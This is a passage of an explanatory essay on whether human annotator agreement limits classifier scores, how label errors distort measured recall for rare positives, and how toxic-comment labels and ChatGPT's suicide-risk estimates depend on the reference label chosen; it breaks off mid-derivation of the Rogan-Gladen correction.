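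They then added training data in steps of 10,000 tweets. The Polish classifier improved up to 150,000 tweets and levelled off at 0.536, just below the annotators' agreement of 0.571. The Slovenian one levelled off at 0.459, compared with an agreement of 0.485. The English one was still improving when the data ran out. Annotator agreement looks like a ceiling for the Polish and Slovenian classifiers, because their scores rose towards it and stopped just below.

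The full results are less tidy than the table, which leaves out datasets with only one annotator. It also leaves out the Albanian and Spanish datasets, whose labels were too inconsistent to be useful. The F1 scores are averages over the negative and positive labels.

| Dataset | Alpha, annotators | Alpha, classifier | F1, annotators | F1, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian Facebook comments | 0.673 | 0.562 | 0.733 | 0.655 |
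| English | 0.613 | 0.516 | 0.675 | 0.630 |
| Polish | 0.571 | 0.528 | 0.666 | 0.677 |
| Environmental issues | 0.510 | 0.397 | 0.530 | 0.429 |
| Slovenian | 0.485 | 0.443 | 0.542 | 0.553 |
| Dow Jones shares | 0.438 | 0.475 | 0.502 | 0.508 |
| Bulgarian | 0.367 | 0.375 | 0.496 | 0.520 |
| German | 0.344 | 0.425 | 0.418 | 0.536 |
| Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian | 0.329 | 0.465 | 0.507 | 0.606 |

Four of the nine classifiers score above the annotators on alpha, and six do on F1. Mozetič and colleagues say the classifier approaches its limit in three cases, Polish, Slovenian and the Dow Jones tweets, but on F1 it slightly exceeds the limit in all three. They argue that when alpha is below 0.4, agreement is too low to indicate how hard the task is. They may be right, but excluding those datasets also removes three of the four classifiers that score above the annotators on alpha.

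The exception in the Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian set isn't a fair comparison. All the tweets that two different people labelled were Serbian, while a single, more consistent annotator labelled each of the other two languages. The classifier therefore had an easier test than the annotators did. The German result is harder to dismiss, since the 95% intervals for the classifier and the annotators don't overlap.

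The plateaus could also have come from the choice of classifiers. Five of the six types were variants of one method, and all six used the same counts of words and word pairs. A newer kind of model might have kept improving on the same tweets. The practical advice is still reasonably sound, though. If a classifier has stopped improving near the level of human agreement, money is probably better spent on better labels than on more labels.

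### Systems that score above the annotators

Boguslav and Cohen looked for published counterexamples and found 20 systems, in six papers, that scored higher than the annotators' agreement. The systems' median score was 0.836, while the median agreement was 0.75. The tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes and detecting lies in court testimony, a task at which people do only slightly better than chance.

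Some of the 20 systems may exceed annotator agreement only because of the choice of statistic. Most of the comparisons are between a system's F1 and the annotators' agreement, and F1 equals kappa only if chance agreement is close to zero. Boguslav and Cohen also argue that the results can't be noise because F1 and agreement are strongly correlated among the 20 systems. But they selected these systems for having an F1 above the agreement level, which produces a correlation even between unrelated numbers. The most convincing example is a competition on clinical notes, where a few systems beat even the agreement between the annotators and the adjudicator who settled their disagreements.

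Simulation avoids these problems because the experimenter controls how the labels arise. In the first experiment by Richie and colleagues, each case has a single feature $x$, and two annotators each label it positive with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$. Each annotator labels half of 1,000 training cases. A logistic regression learns from those labels, and then the model and both annotators label 100 new cases. Over 100 repetitions, the model had an average F1 of 0.67 against the annotators, who had 0.58 against each other. Kappa was about 0.35 between the model and the annotators, and about 0.16 between the two annotators.

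A kappa of 0.16 is very low, so the second experiment made the annotators more consistent. It also let one annotator be stricter than the other, hid a second feature from the model, and in half of the settings had the model sample its answers from its probabilities. The model still scored higher in 46 of 54 settings. It did so, for example, in a fairly realistic setting where the annotators had a kappa of 0.61, differed a little in strictness and used some information that the model lacked.

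The difference in strictness between the two annotators helped the model. It learned a standard between theirs, so it was closer to each annotator than they were to each other.

In all 8 settings where the model lost, the annotators were using the feature hidden from it, and in 7 of them its answers were also random. In the eighth, the hidden feature had its greatest weight and the annotators were most consistent, with no difference in strictness. This matters for escalation because a filter often has less information than the people who label its cases. For example, Claude Code's classifier does not receive the output of the agent's tools, and an annotator who sees that output may well agree with a colleague more often than with the classifier.

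### Why a good guess beats a second annotator

The reason is simple enough to prove in a few lines. Suppose that a share $p$ of all possible annotators would say "escalate" for a given case. Two annotators picked at random agree if both say "escalate" or both say "do not", which has probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2.$$

A classifier that always gives the more popular answer matches a random annotator with probability $\max(p,1-p)$. At $p=0.8$, the annotators agree with each other 68% of the time and the classifier matches one of them 80% of the time. For $p$ of at least one half, the classifier's lead is

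$$p-p^2-(1-p)^2=(1-p)(2p-1),$$

which is never negative. It is zero only if the annotators are evenly split or unanimous, and reaches its maximum of 12.5 percentage points at $p=0.75$. Since the result holds for each case, it holds for any mix of cases.

Both annotators sometimes give the less popular answer. A classifier avoids this if it has enough information to identify the more popular one. The models in the simulations lacked that information, so they did worse than the second annotator.

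The real ceiling on matching a random annotator is therefore the average of $\max(p,1-p)$ over all cases. Estimating $p$ from only a few annotators makes this ceiling look too high. If the wider pool of annotators is evenly split on a case, the ceiling is 50%, but the majority in a sample of three is always at least two thirds and averages 75%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this bias by dividing each case's annotators into two groups, estimating the ceiling from one and testing on the other. If a model still scores above the ceiling, the paper's rule is to suspect an error in the estimate, leaked test labels or a mismatched comparison before calling the model superhuman.

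Mismatched comparisons are common because many benchmarks score the model against a combined label. At $p=0.8$, the popular answer matches the majority of five annotators 94% of the time, but any two of them agree only 68% of the time. *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), which covers the quality of scientific figures, reports that an AI agent came within one point of the average human score on 93.4% of ratings, while pairs of people came within one point of each other on 71.5%. The paper warns against reading this as superhuman performance, since an average is easier to match than one person's score.

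*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) compares an AI judge of images with the majority of four annotators and with each annotator individually. The judge's weighted kappa with the majority was 0.729, higher than that of any human pair. Its kappa with individual annotators was between 0.532 and 0.581, while the average for human pairs was 0.531. The second comparison is the fair one, and in it the judge agreed with the annotators slightly more than they agreed with each other.

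### What agreement does limit

Agreement does put a limit on how accurate the annotators are, if each case has a right answer. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove an upper bound on the average accuracy $\bar a$ of $K$ annotators. Let $A_{ij}$ be the agreement between annotators $i$ and $j$, with $A_{ii}=1$. Then

$$\bar a\le\sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}A_{ij}}.$$

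The theorem assumes that annotators are positively correlated, meaning that each is at least as likely to be right when another is right as they are overall. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so $A_{ij}$ is at least the probability that both are right. By the assumption, that probability is at least the product of their accuracies. Averaging over all pairs then shows that the average agreement is at least $\bar a^2$.

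For two annotators who agree on 80% of cases, the bound is 95%. For ten annotators it is 91%, and it approaches 89% as the number of annotators grows. Xu and colleagues also use a version that leaves out the terms $A_{ii}$, which is tighter but not always true. For example, a perfect annotator and one who tosses a coin agree half the time. That version would limit their average accuracy to 71%, but it is 75%.

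A simpler argument often gives a tighter bound and needs no assumption about correlation. When two annotators disagree, at most one of them is right, so their average accuracy can't exceed $(1+A)/2$, where $A$ is their agreement (or, with more annotators, the average agreement over all pairs). At 80% agreement the limit is 90%, which is tighter than the theorem's bound unless there are more than 20 annotators.

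The bound applies to the annotators, not a classifier, and Xu and colleagues use it to identify classifiers that are better than people. They show that a model's measured accuracy against human labels is a lower bound on its true accuracy, under a second assumption that when the human label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. If the model's lower bound exceeds the annotators' upper bound, the model is better than the average annotator. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with five annotators per item, the annotators' upper bound was 90.4% and a language model called SemBERT scored 91.9%.

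The second assumption is doubtful for most models. A model that learned from human labels has probably learned some of the humans' mistakes, and will repeat them where the label is wrong. Xu and colleagues checked the assumption only on pictures of coloured shapes, where a computer program could supply the right answers, and they recommend collecting some verified labels before relying on it elsewhere.

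To go from a bound to an estimate, suppose that each annotator is right with the same probability $a$ on every case, that there are two possible labels, and that mistakes are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$A=a^2+(1-a)^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad a=\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

The majority of three such annotators is right with probability $a^2(3-2a)$.

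| Agreement | Each annotator right | Majority of three right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 81% |
| 70% | 82% | 91% |
| 80% | 89% | 96% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

Agreement between annotators doesn't cap a classifier's accuracy here either. With 80% agreement, a perfect classifier matches a single annotator 89% of the time and the majority of three 96% of the time, so an evaluator who assumed an 80% ceiling would wrongly reject both scores as impossible.

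### Shared mistakes

The equation for $a$ has a second solution, $1-a$. Annotators who are wrong 89% of the time also agree on 80% of cases. Such a high error rate is unlikely, but agreement alone can't rule it out, so converting agreement to accuracy requires assuming that annotators do better than chance.

Independence is a much less safe assumption, because annotators tend to make mistakes on the same misleading cases. Suppose that 10% of cases mislead every annotator, that mistakes on the rest are independent, and that overall agreement is still 80%. Each annotator is then right 79% of the time, compared with 89% if all mistakes were independent. The majority of three is right 86% of the time instead of 96%, and adding annotators can never raise that above 90%.

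In general, shared mistakes add a term to the equation:

$$A=a^2+(1-a)^2+2c,$$

where $c$ is the probability that both annotators are right minus the $a^2$ expected under independence. As *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) emphasises, this correlation is a separate unknown that the individual error rates don't determine. If $c$ can take any value, 80% agreement is compatible with any accuracy from 10% to 90%. High agreement therefore never proves that labels are accurate, whereas low agreement does prove that some of them are wrong (again assuming that each case has a right answer, which is doubtful where people disagree about values).

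AI models make the problem worse when developers use them as annotators. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 human annotators as the reference label. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula that Gan and colleagues used for repeated attempts at a task, this makes the nine votes worth

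$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}=2.2$$

independent ones. No number of similar models would be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, it was correct 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The whole panel scored 72.0%, and the best single model scored 71.8%.

"Correct" here means agreeing with most of the 100 people, who were themselves divided on many items. Kohli allowed for this by comparing items of similar difficulty, and difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall. Most of the models are also at least a year old, but newer ones don't seem to have become independent. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two frontier models from different developers had a kappa of 0.60 on 90 items, while two human readers had 0.17. Neither figure shows whose labels were right,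 although an evaluator who judged labels by agreement alone would prefer the models'.

### Rare cases and measured recall

For escalation, even very accurate labels can produce misleading scores. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases with 100 positives, suppose the annotator who supplies the reference labels is right on 95% of the positives and 99% of the negatives. The annotator then correctly labels 95 cases as positive but also labels 99 of the 9,900 negatives as positive, so more than half of the 194 positive labels are wrong.

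A perfect classifier escalates exactly the 100 truly positive cases. Only 95 of these have positive labels, and the 99 mislabelled negatives count as misses, so the measured recall is 95/194, or 49%. This equals the precision of the labels and, like it, falls as positive cases become rarer. A perfect classifier's measured recall would be 99% if half of all cases were positive, 91% at a base rate of 10%, and 9% at 0.1%.

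The next table compares the perfect classifier with two others. One is the system from the background section at threshold 0.5, whose mistakes are independent of the annotator's. The other reproduces the annotator's labels, including the mistakes.

| Classifier | True recall | Measured recall | True precision | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 49% | 100% | 95% |
| Earlier example | 75% | 37% | 43% | 41% |
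| Copy of the labels | 95% | 100% | 49% | 100% |

Precision hardly changes in the first two rows, while recall falls by half. The copy gets a perfect score, although about half of its escalations are false alarms. Developers who use these labels to choose between systems will prefer the copy to the perfect classifier. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same effect in medicine, where an imperfect reference test can make a new test look worse or better than it is, depending on whether the two tend to be wrong about the same patients.

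Recall and the false-positive rate normally don't depend on how common positives are, but Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, shows by simulation that they do when the reference labels contain errors. Measured recall may therefore fall after deployment only because positives have become rarer. The example also assumes more reliable annotators than some fields have. Foody cites expert disagreement of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in interpreting satellite images.

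Raw agreement does not reveal this. Two independent annotators with these error rates would agree on 98% of cases, and the conversion formula would correctly estimate each one's accuracy at 99%. But their agreement on the positive label would be only 47%.

If the error rates of the labels are known, an evaluator can correct for them. With label recall $r$, label false-positive rate $f$ and a measured base rate $m$, the true base rate is

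$$\pi=\frac{m-f}{r-f}=\frac{0.0194-0.01}{0.95-0.01}=1\%.$$

The correction is fragile when positives are rare. If the evaluator assumed the labels had a false-positive rate of 1.5% instead of 1%, the formula would give a base rate of 0.47%, less than half the true value.

### Majority vote and adjudication

Collecting more labels for each case removes most of the effect of annotators' mistakes if those mistakes are independent. With three annotators like the one above, the majority label is correct for 99.3% of positives and wrong for only 0.03% of negatives, or about 3 cases. The measured recall of a perfect classifier rises from 49% to 97%, but this requires 30,000 labels instead of 10,000.

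Adjudication gives the same result with fewer labels. Two annotators label every case, and a third person decides only the cases on which they disagree. If the annotators are equally good, the final label is always the one a vote of three would have produced, because a third vote can't change the result when the first two agree. Here they disagree on about 206 cases, so the total is about 20,206 labels. The adjudicator can also be a specialist whose time would be too expensive for the full set. Mozetič and colleagues recommend sending extreme disagreements to a "master" annotator who also writes a short guideline for similar cases.

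The adjudicator never sees a case on which both annotators made the same mistake. Suppose that 50 harmless cases look so alarming that every annotator marks them as positive. Neither method corrects these labels, and the measured recall of a perfect classifier drops to about 65%. To find such cases, the adjudicator also needs to check a sample of those on which the annotators agreed. When positives are rare, it may be practical to check every case that both annotators marked as positive, since there are fewer than 150 in this example.

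Another way to save specialists' time is to predict which cases will be difficult to annotate. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (Yang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) did this for medical text and used the predictions to send cases to suitable annotators. This routing is also an escalation decision, with the same two kinds of error, sending an easy case to a specialist or failing to send a difficult one.

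### The Dawid-Skene model

A majority vote gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. The statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed an alternative in 1979, which estimates each annotator's confusion matrix from the pattern of agreement, without knowing any right answers. It treats the true label of each case as hidden and finds it by repetition:

1. Start with a provisional label for each case, such as the majority vote.
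2. Treat those labels as true, and estimate the base rate and each annotator's recall and false-positive rate.
3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability that each case is positive.
4. Replace the provisional labels with these probabilities, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 is Bayes' rule. If annotator $j$ gives a case the label $\ell_j$, the odds that it is positive are

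$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\prod_{j}\frac{P(\ell_j\mid\text{positive})}{P(\ell_j\mid\text{negative})}.$$

At a base rate of 1%, one "escalate" from the careful annotator in the example multiplies the odds by 95, which gives a probability of 49%. A second "escalate" from an equally careful annotator raises it to 99%. If two careless annotators, who mark 10% of negatives as positive, say "escalate" and the careful one says "do not", the majority label is "escalate", but the probability under the model is only 4%.

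Without other information, the method needs at least three annotators. With two annotators and two labels, the data provide three independent numbers (the shares of the four possible pairs of labels, which must add up to 1), but the model has five unknowns. With three annotators, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two AI annotators and supplied the missing information with 400 human-labelled examples and an assumption that the annotators are more often right than wrong.

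Even with enough annotators, the data can't show which label is "positive" and which is "negative", because the model fits equally well with the two swapped throughout. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) chooses the version that agrees better with the majority vote, which is reasonable unless most annotators are usually wrong.

The model also assumes that annotators make independent mistakes once the true label is fixed. If two annotators tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement makes both look reliable, and the model may give less weight to a third annotator who is right. A variant called GLAD gives each case its own difficulty, which accounts for some shared mistakes. But as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes, GLAD assumes that false positives and false negatives are equally likely, which is a poor fit for rare positives.

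Kohli tested the Dawid-Skene model and accuracy-weighted voting on the panel of nine AI judges. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even with access to the right answers. Reweighting can help when annotators differ in quality, but it can't correct a mistake they all make. Finding those mistakes requires evidence from outside the panel, such as what later happened in a sample of the cases.

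## Toxic comments and annotators who judge differently

In content moderation, a positive case is a comment that ought to go to a moderator. Majority votes and adjudication can correct labels if each case has a right answer, but a rude comment may not have one. Annotators who read it carefully can still disagree about whether it is an attack, so an evaluator has to decide whose judgement the reference label should record before counting errors.

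### One label from ten opinions

The toxic comments that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave to language models came from Wikipedia's discussion pages. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) collected labels for 115,737 comments from the same source. At least ten crowd workers judged whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment, and the majority answer became the label. About a third of the comments were a random sample, of which 0.9% were attacks. The rest came from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, and 16.9% of these comments were attacks.

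The researchers tried several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one with the highest agreement. They also removed workers who did badly on test questions. Krippendorff's alpha was still only 0.45, and most comments did not get a unanimous verdict.

Wulczyn and colleagues trained some classifiers on the majority label and others on the share of workers who saw an attack. If seven of ten workers saw one, the comment's label is 1 under the first method and 0.7 under the second. Training on shares worked better, even for predicting the majority label. For the best type of model, the AUROC rose from 0.959 to 0.966.

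The two kinds of score need different calibration curves. A score trained on vote shares predicts the share of people who would call a comment an attack, while a score trained on majority labels predicts how likely it is that most people would. If 60% of annotators object to each comment scored 0.6, the score is perfectly calibrated as a vote share. It would look badly underconfident if plotted against majority labels, because nearly all of those comments have a positive label.

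Wulczyn and colleagues measured 63% precision and 63% recall at a threshold of 0.425, on comments with attacks at their natural frequency. In 100,000 comments, the classifier would catch about 570 of 900 attacks, miss about 330 and raise about 330 false alarms. They chose this threshold so that misses and false alarms would cancel out when they estimated how common attacks are.

All of these errors are disagreements with the majority. If ten annotators split six to four, a classifier that gives the majority answer is scored as correct, even though four annotators chose the other answer.

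### Separating inconsistency from disagreement

Some of those four might have answered differently on a second reading. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, estimate how many. They define an annotator's primary label as the one that person would give most often if asked the same question repeatedly, with no memory of earlier answers. Their data are not the Wikipedia set but 1.8 million comments from Google's Jigsaw unit, each rated by 4 to 10 people. In about 100,000 instances, someone had rated the same comment again. The method has four steps:

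1. Measure how often annotators contradict themselves. If a share $r$ of repeat answers differ from the first, the formula that converts two annotators' agreement to accuracy also gives the probability that one annotator departs from the primary label, $e=(1-\sqrt{1-2r})/2$. Gordon and colleagues calculate this separately for comments with similar vote shares, because people waver more over borderline ones. Among comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, $r$ was 29.1%, which makes $e$ 17.6%.
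2. Remove the inconsistency from the votes. This is the correction for a base rate measured with imperfect labels, with a label recall of $1-e$ and a label false-positive rate of $e$. If a share $p=0.6$ of the votes are "toxic", the share of annotators with "toxic" as their primary label is

$$p^*=\frac{p-e}{1-2e}=\frac{0.6-0.176}{1-0.352}=65\%.$$

3. Draw ten new labels for each comment at these adjusted odds. (If $e$ is larger than the minority's share of the votes, the minority disappears.)
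4. Score the classifier against every one of the new labels.

The 60–40 split becomes 65–35, so a classifier that labels the comment toxic still contradicts the settled view of about a third of the annotators.

Gordon and colleagues applied this to an LSTM, a kind of neural network common before today's language models. Its AUROC fell from 0.973 to 0.726 and its recall from 83% to 50%, while its precision hardly changed, from 53% to 51%. They also scored an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority answer, which fell from perfect scores to an AUROC of 0.734, a precision of 77% and a recall of 49%. That recall means about half of all settled "toxic" judgements concerned comments that most annotators had called harmless. On two tasks with clearer answers, the same classifier kept an accuracy of 99.7% for choosing the right meaning of a word and 91.1% for naming the object in a picture.

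These 2021 figures are rough estimates. A second way of estimating $e$, which needs no repeat ratings, gave the imaginary classifier a recall of 62% instead of 49%. Gordon and colleagues also checked the method on 577 comments that some annotators had rated at least three times. An annotator's most frequent answer to such a comment shows their primary label fairly directly. The adjustment brought accuracy only 27% closer to the value based on those answers, and AUROC 36% closer.

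### Three reference labels for the same decisions

The choice of reference label can change a system's score even if its decisions stay the same. In an invented example, a system processes 1,000 comments, each labelled by ten annotators, three of whom belong to the group the comments most often target.

| Comments | Annotators who would escalate | Comments most of the targeted group would escalate | System's decision |
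|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 of 10 | 40 | Escalate |
| 60 | 6 of 10 | 50 | Escalate |
| 100 | 3 of 10 | 60 | Do not escalate |
| 800 | none | 0 | Do not escalate |

An evaluator could score escalation decisions against the majority vote, the full distribution of votes or the judgement of the targeted group. With the full distribution and ten annotators, each vote counts as a tenth of a comment, so escalating a comment that six annotators called toxic and four did not adds 0.6 to the correct escalations and 0.4 to the false alarms.

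| Reference label | Correct escalations | False alarms | Misses | Correct non-escalations | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 100% | 100% |
| Distribution of votes | 72 | 28 | 30 | 870 | 72% | 71% |
| Targeted group's majority | 90 | 10 | 60 | 840 | 90% | 60% |

The reference label also affects which threshold looks best. Suppose a miss counts three times as much as a false alarm, and the operator considers lowering the threshold to include the 100 comments with three votes. With the majority label as the reference, lowering the threshold raises the weighted error total from 0 to 100. With the distribution of votes, it lowers the total from 118 to 98, and with the targeted group's judgement, from 190 to 50.

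The example also shows a flaw in Gordon and colleagues' claim that the imaginary classifier's scores are the highest any classifier could achieve. The claim is true of accuracy, but not of recall, where the LSTM did slightly better, or of AUROC. A classifier that answers only yes or no gives the same rank to a comment with three objectors and one that nobody minds. In the invented example, the system's yes-or-no answers have an AUROC of 0.84 against the distribution of votes, while a score equal to the vote share would have 0.97. The fall from 0.97 to 0.73 therefore doesn't establish a limit on how well a model can rank comments.

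### Does a policy need a single answer?

A platform has to either remove a comment or keep it, and its users need to know the rule in advance. If the platform decides by a written policy, the right label is whatever the policy requires, and disagreement among annotators may show only that the policy is unclear.

Some evidence suggests that clearer criteria help. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) used a list of what counts as a personal attack, including vulgar insults, condescension and accusations of ignorance. Two annotators agreed on 96 of 100 comments, with a kappa of 0.69. The test was small, as these figures imply that at least one annotator called nine comments attacks and both agreed on about five of those. When 40 students marked the attacking passages in about 1,100 of the Wikipedia comments for *Extractive Adversarial Networks*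 (2018), alpha was 0.53, a little above the original 0.45. However, Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech barely improved their agreement.

Some apparent disagreement also disappears when annotators discuss it. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about the reasoning behind toxic comments, annotators gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accepted some differing answers as equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most remaining disagreements came from different readings that the annotators recognised as valid.

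The opposing position is that a majority label hides whose judgement counts. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, argues that majority voting silences minority perspectives by treating them as noise. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) provides evidence that the disagreement is more than carelessness. It examines posts that some annotators labelled hateful and others merely offensive, along with the words they highlighted to justify their choice. The overlap between two annotators' highlights averaged 0.59 if they chose different labels and 0.57 if they chose the same one. They apparently noticed the same words but drew the line between offensive and hateful in different places. The highlights don't show whether each annotator would choose the same label again, which Gordon and colleagues measure with repeat ratings.

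Which comments people would remove depends partly on their gender and race. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, analysed the judgements of 16,221 Americans on 102,463 online comments. After adjusting for which comments people saw, they estimate that women would remove 33% and men 30%, while Asian respondents would remove 39% and Black respondents 35%. In their simulations, moderation teams that were 10% men reduced the toxicity women perceived by 22.5%, compared with 12% for teams that were 90% men. Even when a majority of five moderators decided, Black respondents remained less protected than white ones until about 60% of the moderators were Black. These results mainly concern misses, so a full comparison would also count each group's false alarms, the comments it wanted to keep but the team removed.

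Both positions can be right, because guidelines help annotators draw a line consistently, but someone must first decide where it goes. A written policy also expresses the judgement of the people who wrote it. *Jury Learning* makes the choice explicit by letting a developer specify which people, and in what proportion, make up the jury that determines a classifier's answer. When practitioners chose their own juries, 14% of the classifier's decisions changed, though this doesn't show which decisions were better.

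When annotators split six to four on removing a comment, escalation means the system doesn't have to decide, but the disagreement remains. A single moderator drawn from the same population as the annotators would remove the comment about six times in ten, so the result would depend on who was on duty. Trained moderators disagree too. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which the moderators of one Reddit forum disagreed on 29% of removed posts. Disputed comments therefore need a panel or a tie-breaking rule, not just a human reviewer.

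### How many ratings each comment needs

Ten votes give only a rough estimate of how a wider population would divide. If 60% of all possible annotators would escalate a comment, a panel of ten has a majority for escalation 63% of the time, a tie 20% of the time and a majority against it 17% of the time. A panel of 25 has a majority for escalation 85% of the time.

Wulczyn and colleagues stopped at ten annotators per comment because further votes added little. They used one group of annotators to predict the majority label of ten others. The AUROC was 0.885 when the predicting group had one annotator, 0.971 with five and 0.985 with ten. Most comments are clear enough for ten votes to suffice, but the borderline ones, which matter most for setting a threshold, need more.

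*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found in simulations based on real datasets that 5 to 10 ratings per item were too few to compare two systems reliably on many measures. With 1,000 items, detecting a difference in mean absolute error, the average gap between a model's ratings and people's, took at least 25 ratings per item. Counting how often one model came closer to people's ratings than the other worked better with more items and fewer ratings of each.

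Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, added the fact that one person usually rates many items. On a set of toxic comments, this raised the number of ratings needed to compare accuracy from 500 to 2,500. The best way to spend them also depended on the measure:

| Data and measure | Total ratings | Ratings per item | Items |
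|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, recall | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 |
| Toxic comments, error in vote shares | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |
| Chatbot conversations, recall | 2,500 | 40 | about 63 |
| Chatbot conversations, error in vote shares | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

These are minimums for an easy comparison, because Pandita and colleagues made the worse system by randomly changing 30% of its answers. Two real systems usually differ much less. Ten conversations also can't represent the variety of cases a deployed system handles, even if 100 people rate each one.

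Fewer ratings can be enough to answer a simpler question. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether a language model can stand in for human annotators. With three ratings per item, the models that passed on 300 items usually also passed on about 100 items.

### Predicting the votes

If a model can predict the distribution of votes, an operator can set a numerical threshold for escalation, such as escalating any comment that at least a quarter of annotators would object to. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to predict such distributions, which 15 teams entered. Its four datasets cover irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and inference rather than toxicity, but whether a reply is ironic is also a yes-or-no judgement on which annotators disagree.

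On the irony data, the best system's predicted share of "ironic" votes was off by 21 percentage points on average. A baseline that gave every reply the same distribution was off by 26. Each reply had only about five annotators, which limits how low this error can go. If 30% of all people would call a reply ironic, the share in a sample of five differs from 30% by 17 points on average. A better model can't remove that part of the error, but more ratings per reply in the test set would reduce it.

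The teams could also predict how each individual annotator would label a reply. The winner was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer, and no other team did significantly better than that baseline on the irony data. Seeing an annotator's earlier labels helped the winning system greatly. Age, gender and other personal details had a negligible effect on it, although nationality and ethnicity helped another team's smaller model.

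This is consistent with the small average differences between some of the groups that Chen and Lee studied. Knowing that someone is a woman does little to help predict how she will judge one comment, so an evaluator who wants a group's judgement has to ask a large enough number of its members. Predicting that judgement with a model is riskier, because every annotator in the competition's test data had also appeared in the training data. As Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't show how well such systems predict the judgements of new annotators.

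## ChatGPT's detection of suicide risk and psychosis

OpenAI looks for ChatGPT users whose conversations in a given week suggest that they are suicidal or losing touch with reality. These positive cases are several times rarer than personal attacks on Wikipedia, which made up 0.9% of ordinary comments. Because positive cases are so rare, a tiny change in the detector's error rate can change the estimated number of people at risk by hundreds of thousands.

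### What follows a detection

The mildest response is a change in how ChatGPT answers. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions, reply with sympathy and direct the user to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States. Separate classifiers block replies that break these rules. OpenAI admitted that the classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of content and said it was adjusting their thresholds. By October 2025 it was also routing sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

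Since May 2026, adult users have been able to nominate a friend, relative or caregiver as a trusted contact (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). If the automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then aim to assess the case within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message with a notice that self-harm came up and a request to check in, but none of the conversation. As of August 2025, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, although it might refer threats to other people.

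These responses call for different thresholds. Showing a crisis line to someone who doesn't need it does little harm. If failing to show it to someone at risk is 100 times as bad as showing it needlessly, ChatGPT should show it whenever the probability of risk exceeds about 1%. A needless message to a relative does more harm. If a missed notice were only four times as bad as a needless one, the threshold would be 20%. OpenAI has published neither its thresholds nor its scores, so outsiders can't draw a calibration curve. For teenagers' accounts, where parents can receive similar alerts, OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* accepts some false alarms as better than staying silent.

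### From flagged users to users at risk

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how common three kinds of warning sign were:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

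In the first row, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) converts the 0.15% into roughly 1.2 million people a week, which implies about 800 million weekly users. OpenAI called the figures an initial analysis and warned that they might change materially.

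OpenAI says in a footnote that detecting these cases with useful recall means accepting some false positives, just as an accurate test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening, estimates the true rate from the flagged rate. It is the formula that corrected a base rate for annotators' mistakes earlier. Let $m$ be the share of users the detector flags, $\pi$ the true share of positive users, $r$ the recall and $s$ the specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. The flagged users are the positives the detector catches plus the negatives it flags by mistake:

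$$m=r\pi+(1-s)(1-\pi).$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi=\frac{m+s-1}{r+s-1}.$$

Suppose the detector flags 0.15% of users, with a recall of 80% and a specificity of 99.9% (both assumed). Then

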